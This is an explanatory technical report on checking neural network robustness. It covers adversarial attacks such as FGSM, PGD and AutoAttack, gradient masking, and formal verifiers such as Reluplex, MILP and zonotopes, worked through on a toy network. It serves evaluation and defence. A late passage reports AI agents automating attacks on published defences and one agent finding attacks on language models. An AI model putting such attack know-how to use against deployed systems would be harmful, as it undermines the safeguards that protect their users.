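# Adversarial testing and formal verification of neural network robustness: what each can check, by type of constraint

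## What a robustness check asks

A neural network is robust to a stated set of small input changes if its answer stays correct under all of them. Adversarial testing searches for a change in that set that makes the network answer incorrectly, while formal verification tries to prove that no such change exists.

Interest in the subject grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier mislabel an image. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) collects several cases, including one in which changing a single pixel made a network confuse a green traffic light with a red one. The problem also affects text. In another case, two misspelt words changed a network's classification of a medical record from positive to negative.

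Accuracy on an ordinary test set does not measure robustness, because the test set does not contain the altered inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that, for the same reason, a network cannot learn robustness from data alone. It is also impossible to test every alteration, since even a single image usually has infinitely many.

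### Classifiers, logits and margins

A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. One of the most popular is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer applies no ReLU and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The network assigns the label with the highest logit.

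The margin is the true label's logit minus the highest of the other logits. The network is right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. A margin of exactly zero is a tie. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) counts a tie as a failure, while Huang and colleagues count it as a pass. This report uses the stricter definition.

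Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain verification methods on a toy network with two inputs, each of which may range from -1 to 1 around an original input of (0, 0). An even smaller network of the same kind makes a convenient running example. It has inputs x1 and x2, two hidden units, and three labels called y, A and C:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
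- h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
- logit of y = b
- logit of A = h1 + h2
- logit of C = 1

The true label is y. Its logit is a fixed number b to keep the arithmetic short, though in a real classifier it would vary with the input like the others. At the original input (0, 0), both hidden units are zero, so the logits are 0 for A and 1 for C, and the network is correct whenever b is above 1. The example uses two versions of the network, one with b = 2.5 and one with b = 1.5. Both classify the original input correctly, with margins of 1.5 and 0.5.

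### The question and its negation

A robustness check needs a perturbation set, which contains every permitted altered version of one input. For the small network, this set is the square where x1 and x2 each range from -1 to 1.

Someone has to choose this set of altered inputs. Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input close to the original that a person would still label the same way but the network labels differently. A person can't review every altered image, so in practice a mathematical condition, such as a small distance from the original, replaces the person's judgement. Meng and colleagues note that if the set is too small, the check reveals little about how robust the network is, and if it is too large, some of the inputs differ so much from the original that a new label is reasonable.

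Once the perturbation set is fixed, the question is whether it contains an input x′ on which the network fails. Such an x′ is called a counterexample, or adversarial example. The network is robust at the original input if no counterexample exists, meaning that it gives the true label for every x′ in the set. This is true exactly when the smallest margin in the set is above zero.

With b = 2.5, the small network is robust on the square, and its smallest margin there is 0.5. With b = 1.5, it is not robust, because at (1, 0) label A scores 2 and the true label scores only 1.5.

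The order of "for every" and "there is" matters in such statements. Huang and colleagues' verbal description requires the same label to score highest at every input in the region. The formula they print beside it requires only that some label score highest at each input, which is true of every network.

Verification tools take the question in its existence form. Cordeiro and colleagues write the property to be proved as "P implies Q", where P is a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. A counterexample is then an input that satisfies P and violates Q. The standard language for such questions, VNN-LIB, has no way to write "for every", so whoever writes the query has to negate the property by hand and describe the counterexample instead. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language a formal meaning along these lines: a query is satisfiable if some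 input makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For the small network the assertions are:

- x1 is at least -1 and at most 1
- x2 is at least -1 and at most 1
- the logit of A is at least b, or the logit of C is at least b

The last line uses "or" because any wrong label counts as a misclassification. A query for a real image classifier has the same structure but is much longer. Cordeiro and colleagues mention one with a couple of thousand lines, for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes.

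### Three verdicts

A check can end in three ways. "Violated" means that the tool found a counterexample, "proven" means that it showed none exists, and "unknown" means that it did neither, often because time ran out. In competition files, "violated" is written as "sat" (satisfiable) and "proven" as "unsat" (unsatisfiable), because the query describes a counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the field's annual competition scores each verdict. Each problem instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct "violated" or "proven" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a single error cancels fifteen correct answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. This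 is reasonable, because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, whereas a claim that no violation exists concerns every point in the set.

One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool in which the three verdicts are easy to see. It first runs a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. It returns "unsat" if the bounds exclude a violation and "unknown" otherwise.

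A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reports a property as either proven or violated. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound.

*FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes soundness as "no false positives", while Meng and colleagues describe it as the absence of false negatives. The two descriptions mean the same thing, because a "positive" is a certificate in the first and an alarm in the second.

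SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples many inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. This answer can be wrong, because the search may have missed the worst input and so found a range narrower than the true one. The competition report describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

Incompleteness is a milder fault. An incomplete verifier typically encloses the network's possible outputs in a larger and simpler set. If the enclosure is too loose, it contains failures that the network never produces, and the tool has to return "unknown" for a robust network. A verifier that overestimated how high A can score on the square could return "unknown" for the version with b = 2.5. Meng and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time,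 in which tools usually give up one. Early verifiers, which worked on small networks, tended to give up speed. Later ones more often give up completeness so that they can handle larger networks while staying sound.

An adversarial test doesn't fit this scheme because it can return "violated" or "unknown" but never "proven". Attacks are heuristic and can miss counterexamples, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Some papers still group attacks with methods that produce proofs. *E-Globe* (2026), for instance, lists gradient-based attacks among the "incomplete verifiers". When a proof method succeeds, it has covered every input in the set, whereas a failed attack has covered only the inputs it tried.

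### Bounds on robust accuracy

Everything so far concerns one original input. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) calls this local robustness and contrasts it with global robustness, which concerns a whole population of inputs. To rate a network, researchers commonly repeat the local check over a test set and count the results. They want to know the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have no counterexample in their perturbation sets.

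Adversarial testing gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a researcher attacks every correctly classified image and counts those that the attack fails to break. The count includes every robust image, since no attack can break one, and any image whose counterexample the attack missed. The accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as the robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower this bound.

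A proof bounds the same number from below. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved robustness. If the verifier is sound, all of these are truly robust, but the count leaves out robust images on which the verifier gave up. Put together:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ ordinary accuracy

The last step holds because the original input belongs to its own perturbation set. The chain also helps catch mistakes. If certified accuracy were higher than accuracy under attack, at least one image would have both a proof and a counterexample, so one of the tools would have to be faulty. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both accuracies for its own networks, and certified accuracy does not exceed accuracy under attack at any perturbation size it tested.

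The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis and colleagues measured both bounds for two networks of identical architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its full range. They had trained one network to make it easier to verify. It withstood AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on 36.69% of the images, and the verifier certified 35.84%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point.

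The other network was trained only on adversarial examples. It withstood the attacks on 41.99% of the images, but the verifier reached no result for any of the first ten within a limit of 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues report its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Its robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between zero and 41.99%. It may well be the more robust of the two, but these figures cannot establish which one is, since a certified accuracy near zero may mean only that the proofs were too hard to find.

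### The two parts of a constraint

A check's constraint is the condition that defines it. The input part, which corresponds to P, specifies which altered inputs are permitted, and the output part, which corresponds to the negation of Q, specifies which outputs count as failure.

The input part need not refer to an original input. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, a network advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. The network takes five measurements, including distance, angles and speeds, and picks one of five advisories. One property its engineers wrote down is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The input part of this property is a range for each measurement, and the output part is one forbidden advisory.

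Dreossi and colleagues further divide the input part of a robustness check. One condition requires the altered input to be admissible, for example by keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, and another limits its distance from the original. The output condition can be met either by any wrong label or only by one particular wrong label. A particular label is harder for an attacker to reach, so a network may resist attacks that aim for one and still fail when any wrong label counts.

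*CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) presents a testing tool that accepts constraints written as logical formulas, and tries it on three main types of constraint for images. A norm-ball constraint restricts the input to everything within a distance ε of the original. The square for the small network is an example, with ε = 1 and distance measured by the largest change to any single input. A flow constraint restricts the input to images made by moving the original's pixels along a smooth field of small displacements. A disguised constraint restricts the output, requiring the network to give a wrong label and rank the true label second. The paper's definition of this constraint sets no limit on how far the altered image may be from the original.

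## How adversarial tests search for a failing input

An adversarial test runs the network on one candidate input after another until one fails or time runs out. Tests differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate. The most common ones follow a gradient, which measures how fast some score of the network changes with each input value. Computing a gradient takes only a little longer than running the network, so these tests work even on very large networks.

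The score that an attack tries to raise is a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the same kind of quantity that training lowers. To compute cross-entropy, the attack converts the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), and takes −log p_y, where y is the true label. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows as the probability of the true label falls.

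### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, 0 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero entry moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the network were linear, no other change within the norm ball would raise the loss more. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m. The FGSM step then raises the score by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for this buildup to explain why faint changes work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten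 digits, one step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a small neural network to 89.4%.

An attacker who wants a specific wrong label computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this version of FGSM and stresses that the method was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

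FGSM fails on the small network with b = 1.5. At the original input (0, 0), both ReLUs receive zero, and software normally treats a ReLU's slope there as zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM returns the original input, although (1, 0) is a counterexample.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, repeats the step and starts from a random point:

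x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity ball, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original. The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, so the attack raises the loss.

With α = 1 and a start at (0.1, 0), PGD on the small network goes as follows:

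1. Both hidden units output 0.1. The logits are 1.5 for y, 0.2 for A and 1 for C, so the network is still right.
2. Raising x1 raises both hidden units, while raising x2 raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The gradient of the loss is about (0.29, 0), and its sign is (1, 0).
3. The step leads to (1.1, 0), which lies outside the square, and the projection moves it back to (1, 0).
4. Label A now scores 2 against 1.5 for the true label, so the search has found a counterexample.

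Starting from (-0.1, 0), the same attack does not move. Both ReLUs receive −0.1 and output zero, and they still output zero after any slight change to the input. The gradient is therefore zero, so every step returns the same point. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out that an idealised, continuous version of PGD also halts wherever the gradient is zero, even if the loss has not reached a maximum there.

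Testers usually restart from other random points and keep the worst result. In the small network, the dead zone is the triangle where x1 is below −|x2|, which covers a quarter of the square. PGD with α = 1 succeeds within two steps from almost anywhere else, so the chance that five random starts all fail is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. For a real network, nobody knows how large the dead zones are, so the number of failed restarts doesn't give a probability that the network is robust.

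Mądry and colleagues tested how much restarts matter by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. A search that runs smoothly also doesn't show that a network is robust. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and found that adversarially trained networks with similar average loss curves had substantially different robust accuracies.

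### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the step size and the loss to the user, and a poor choice of either makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove these choices. Its core, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss.

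AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also aimed at nine labels in turn
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients

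The small network shows why aiming at one label at a time can help. An attack meant to shrink the margin fails at (0.1, 0) because the wrong label with the highest logit there is C, whose logit never changes. The same attack aimed at A has a gradient of (2, 0) to follow.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that use no randomness. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The result for the remaining network was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists eleven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection,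 that still score 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD with 100 steps.

### Searching without gradients

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, generates many random or slightly altered inputs and checks the output for each. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, does this for many inputs in parallel. Fuzzing would work well on the small network with b = 1.5, because 9/64 of the square (about 14%) consists of counterexamples.

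Random noise works far less well on images. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so its average effect is zero. If all n weights have the same size, the typical effect of random noise grows with √n, while that of an FGSM step grows with n. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values, an FGSM step changes the score about 388 times as much as random noise typically does.

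Most tools therefore guide the random search. DLFuzz favours inputs that activate hidden units which earlier inputs left inactive. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of inputs, scores each one, and produces the next generation by combining and mutating the best. Query-only attacks such as Square Attack make a random change, query the network for its new scores, and keep the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. They suit a tester who can use a network but not inspect it. They can also beat gradient attacks, and Square Attack was most often the strongest attack in AutoAttack on MNIST.

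Guided sampling does well on networks with few inputs. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) applied it to the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, and found most of the violations orders of magnitude faster than two verifiers did. The search needed 36 samples on one network and nearly 70,000 on another, where four of the 100 runs missed an existing violation.

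### Turning a constraint into a loss

The gradient attacks above assume a norm ball and a wrong label. To search under other constraints, Nagisetty and colleagues convert a logical formula into a constraint loss, which is zero if an input satisfies the formula and positive otherwise. Their main rules are:

- "t is at most t′" becomes max(t − t′, 0)
- "t differs from t′" becomes a fixed penalty if the two are equal, and zero otherwise
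- "P and Q" becomes the sum of the two losses
- "P or Q" becomes the product of the two losses

The last two rules work because losses are never negative. A sum of losses is zero only if every term is zero, while a product is zero if any factor is zero.

For the small network, a counterexample must lie in the square and give A or C a logit of at least 1.5. Inside the square, the input part of the loss is zero, so the loss equals the output part, max(1.5 − A, 0) × max(1.5 − C, 0). At (0.1, 0) the loss is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so the search lowers the loss by increasing x1. At (1, 0) the first factor is zero, so the loss is zero.

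This version has a useful gradient because it compares logits. Nagisetty and colleagues instead write misclassification as the condition that the altered input's label differs from the original label. The "differs" rule turns this condition into a penalty, which in their experiments is 0.5 if the labels agree and zero if they differ. The penalty is constant except for a jump where the label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

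The direction has to come from a second loss. The full algorithm, constrained gradient descent (CGD), takes a network, a constraint, a target label and a step size α:

1. Convert the constraint into a constraint loss.
2. Start from a random input.
3. Stop if the constraint loss is zero and the network assigns the target label.
4. Otherwise compute the gradient of the constraint loss and the gradient of an ordinary classification loss for the target label, add them, and subtract α times the sum from the input.
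5. Return to step 3, and report "incomplete" if time runs out.

Under a norm-ball constraint, the constraint loss can only pull the input back towards the ball, so the search relies on the classification loss to find a wrong label. On the small network, with cross-entropy aimed at label A and α = 1, the search starts at x1 = 0.1 and moves to 1.81, well outside the square. There the constraint loss outweighs the classification loss and pulls the input back, first to 1.13 and then to 0.99, which is a valid counterexample.

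PGD would never have left the square, because the formula of Mądry and colleagues projects at every step. Nagisetty and colleagues instead describe PGD as projecting only after the descent has finished. Projection is easy for a norm ball, where it amounts to clipping. For an arbitrary formula, finding the nearest permitted input may be as hard as the original problem. CGD avoids this because it only needs terms that it can differentiate. However, its two gradients can oppose each other, and Nagisetty and colleagues suggest weighting them separately. Like PGD, CGD can also stall where its gradients are zero. Both are zero at (-0.1, 0), where only the small amount of noise that the tool adds could move the search.

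DNNF, a tool by David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer, rewrites the problem so that an unmodified attack can search for violations of a property. It builds the property into the network, so that violating the property becomes the same as misclassifying an input. For the rule that an ACAS Xu network must not advise "clear of conflict", extra layers after the output could compute one score for "rule kept" and another for "rule broken", and an attack would then try to flip the label from the first to the second. According to the tool's description in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), this also covers properties that compare an output directly with an input. The competition version ran its own form of PGD on the rewritten problem, but DNNF also accepts attacks from public libraries. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical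 Systems* (2025) uses DNNF with such library attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on networks that imitate physical control systems.

CGD needs a loss function that fits the constraint, while DNNF can reuse any improvement in ordinary attacks. Both stall if the gradients they follow don't lead toward a failing input.

### Gradient masking

A gradient attack may fail because the network is robust, or because failing inputs exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. The second case, called gradient masking, is the main way tests overstate robustness.

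Multiplying all logits by a constant is enough to cause this. Making the small network's logits 100 times larger changes no input's label, so every counterexample remains. At (0.1, 0) the logits become 150, 20 and 100, and the probability of A falls to about 10^−57. This is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The cross-entropy gradient also vanishes, so PGD fails from the same point where it succeeded before.

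Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network, where almost all gradients were zero until the logits were divided by a constant. Their DLR loss avoids the problem by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so any scaling of the logits cancels out. On another network, with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% when it used cross-entropy but reduced it to zero when it used DLR. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses a loss designed to reduce such rounding errors.

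Many defences mask gradients by their very design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on this. They distinguished three causes and gave an answer to each:

- Some defences process the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. The attack runs the real operation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.
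- Others transform the image at random, so that each gradient is a noisy sample. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group passes the image through a long loop of computations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attack searches over a different set of variables that bypasses the loop.

These methods completely broke six of the seven defences that masked gradients and partially broke the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

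Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that masking is likely: a one-step attack works better than a many-step one, query-only attacks work better than gradient attacks, random sampling finds counterexamples that gradient attacks miss, or a larger ε does not make the attack more successful. With no limit on the change, an attack should succeed on every image. The search stuck at (-0.1, 0) would fail this test because it stays stuck however large the square becomes.

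Masking can also happen by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work showing that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and a third setting.

### Adaptive attacks and the quality of attack code

The attacks that Athalye and colleagues devised are adaptive, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack cannot replace them, and its creators, Croce and Hein, call it a minimal test. In a widely used 2019 checklist, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and evidence that each attack has converged, as summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2025).

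Adaptive testing has no natural end point. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence against query-only attacks that adds a consistent bias to the outputs they use. Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias, and the defence did better than two rivals against both an averaging attack and one that reverses direction when progress stalls. These results cover only two attack strategies, and another may still succeed.

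Even a well-chosen attack can be badly programmed. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks under equal computing budgets. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result that any of the attacks achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A reported accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the exact code used.

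Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, and researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. Their agent had to run each defence, make it differentiable, apply FGSM and then extend this to PGD. With the model that did best on the published defences, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Of the 40 failures, 29 came in the first two stages, before any attack. In the final version of the study, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises.

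Later systems invent attack algorithms as well as applying known ones. In *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes a set of attacks on image classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, then uses the best-scoring ones to guide the next round. The resulting attacks beat expert-designed ones using the same amount of computation. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an agent found attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated search.

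## How verification and reachability methods prove there is no failing input

A verifier has to reach a conclusion about infinitely many inputs without running the network on each one. One way is to write the network and the property as a system of equations and inequalities and show that the system has no solution. Another is to enclose all possible outputs in a simpler set and check that this set contains no failure. Most current tools combine the two by splitting the problem into cases until a simple enclosure is tight enough for each. Many of these techniques come from verifying ordinary software, as Meng and colleagues note.

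The small network with b = 2.5 is robust on the square, so we can use it to compare how close each method comes to a proof. Label C always scores 1, so it never has the highest score, and a proof only has to show that the logit of A, h1 + h2, stays below 2.5. The true maximum of that logit is 2. The inputs of the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

### Exact encodings

Weighted sums are linear, and linear programming (LP) solvers handle large systems of linear equations and inequalities efficiently. ReLUs make verification harder because each one follows one of two linear rules. An active ReLU outputs its input, and an inactive one outputs zero. Trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs means solving up to 2^n linear problems for n ReLUs, which is about 10^90 for a network with 300.

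Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to postpone this choice. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over logical cases with a specialised solver for arithmetic. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. Starting from a trial assignment, it repairs one broken condition after another. If the question is whether A can reach 1.5 (the version with b = 1.5), a run could go as follows:

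1. All variables start at zero, which breaks the condition on A. The solver raises h1 to 1.5.
2. Now h1 is 1.5 but its input z1 is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The solver raises z1 to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
3. This makes z2 equal to 0.5, so h2 must also be 0.5. A is now 2, every condition holds, and (1, 0.5) is a counterexample.

In this run, Reluplex never had to assume that a ReLU was active or inactive. If repairs to a ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits on it, solving the problem once with the ReLU active and once with it inactive. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only after five repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive. Proving the "clear of conflict" rule for 42 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours in total.

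Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Its default search, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from agreeing and tries to reduce the total to zero, which would give a counterexample. If the search gets stuck, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. At every step it also computes bounds of the kind described below, which can fix more ReLUs without a split.

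Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the choice between the two rules as a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Take a ReLU h = max(0, z) whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode it exactly with a switch a:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u · a
- h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)
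- a is 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and a = 1 forces h to equal z. A general-purpose solver then searches over the switches. The small network has two switches, so there are four combinations. The highest value of A is 0 when both ReLUs are inactive and 2 in each of the other three cases. These values are all below 2.5, which proves the property.

A ReLU is unstable if its input can be positive or negative within the perturbation set, and only unstable ReLUs need a switch. Tjeng and colleagues' tool, MIPVerify, therefore starts by bounding the input of every ReLU. It uses a fast method first and a slower LP-based one only where the sign is still undecided. On one MNIST classifier, this ordering cut the average time per image from 7.77 to 3.52 seconds. Computing the bounds over all valid images, instead of only the perturbation set, raised the average to 57.96 seconds. The tool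 could verify some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because so many of them were stable.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any method for bounding a network's outputs. It computes a lowest and a highest value for every unit, layer by layer. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight.

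In the small network, x1 and x2 range from −1 to 1, so z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2. The hidden units h1 and h2 range from 0 to 2, and A ranges from 0 to 4. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This bound is correct, but it is negative, so the verdict is "unknown".

The ranges for z1 and z2 are exact, because x1 and x2 vary independently. The error comes from adding h1 and h2. While h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if a single input could produce both. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

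### The linear bound for an unstable ReLU

A tighter method has to keep track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. It can do this with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains all true behaviours of the network and perhaps some false ones. The MILP encoding gives one if the switch a may take any value between 0 and 1. Multiplying h ≤ z − l(1 − a) by u, multiplying h ≤ u · a by −l, and adding the results cancels a and leaves (u − l)h ≤ u(z − l). Dividing by u − l gives the standard linear upper bound:

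h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper bound on h is the straight line from zero at z = l to u at z = u. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), this triangle is the smallest convex shape with straight sides that contains the graph.

Both ReLUs in the small network have l = −2 and u = 2, so h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding the two gives:

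h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. Since x1 is at most 1, A is at most 3 and the margin is at least −0.5. The bound has improved by 1, but the verdict is still "unknown". The remaining error arises because the triangles allow points that the network never produces. At (1, 0), for example, the relaxation allows both hidden units to be 1.5, while their true value is 1.

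A stable ReLU needs no relaxation because it follows a single linear rule. In a ReLU network, therefore, only the unstable units introduce error, as *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) points out. Zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets differ in how they carry the relaxation of these units through the layers.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus a weighted sum of free parameters, each ranging from −1 to 1. Units can share parameters, which preserves the relations between their values. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly. An unstable ReLU adds a new parameter to cover the uncertainty about its output.

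For the small network, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Then z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. The usual zonotope relaxation of a ReLU is a parallelogram whose top side is the linear upper bound and whose bottom side runs parallel to it. Here, this gives:

- h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
- h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
- A = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2

A therefore ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound is the same as before, but the lower bound is looser than the interval bound of 0 because the parallelogram extends below zero.

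AI² was the first tool to use such enclosures on neural networks, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). It supported intervals, zonotopes and general polyhedra. Its successors include DeepZ, a zonotope method with rules tailored to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units. The verifier ERAN offers several of these successors. CORA, from Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, also use zonotopes and run them on graphics processors (GPUs), which handle many enclosures at once.

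### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly and CROWN bound each unit from above and below by linear functions of earlier units. The upper and lower lines need not be parallel, so they can fit a ReLU more closely than a parallelogram does. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) ranks DeepPoly as more precise than zonotopes for neural networks.

Both methods get their final bounds by working backwards from the output, a procedure called back-substitution. To find a lower bound on the margin, they go through the following steps:

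1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Write the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set.

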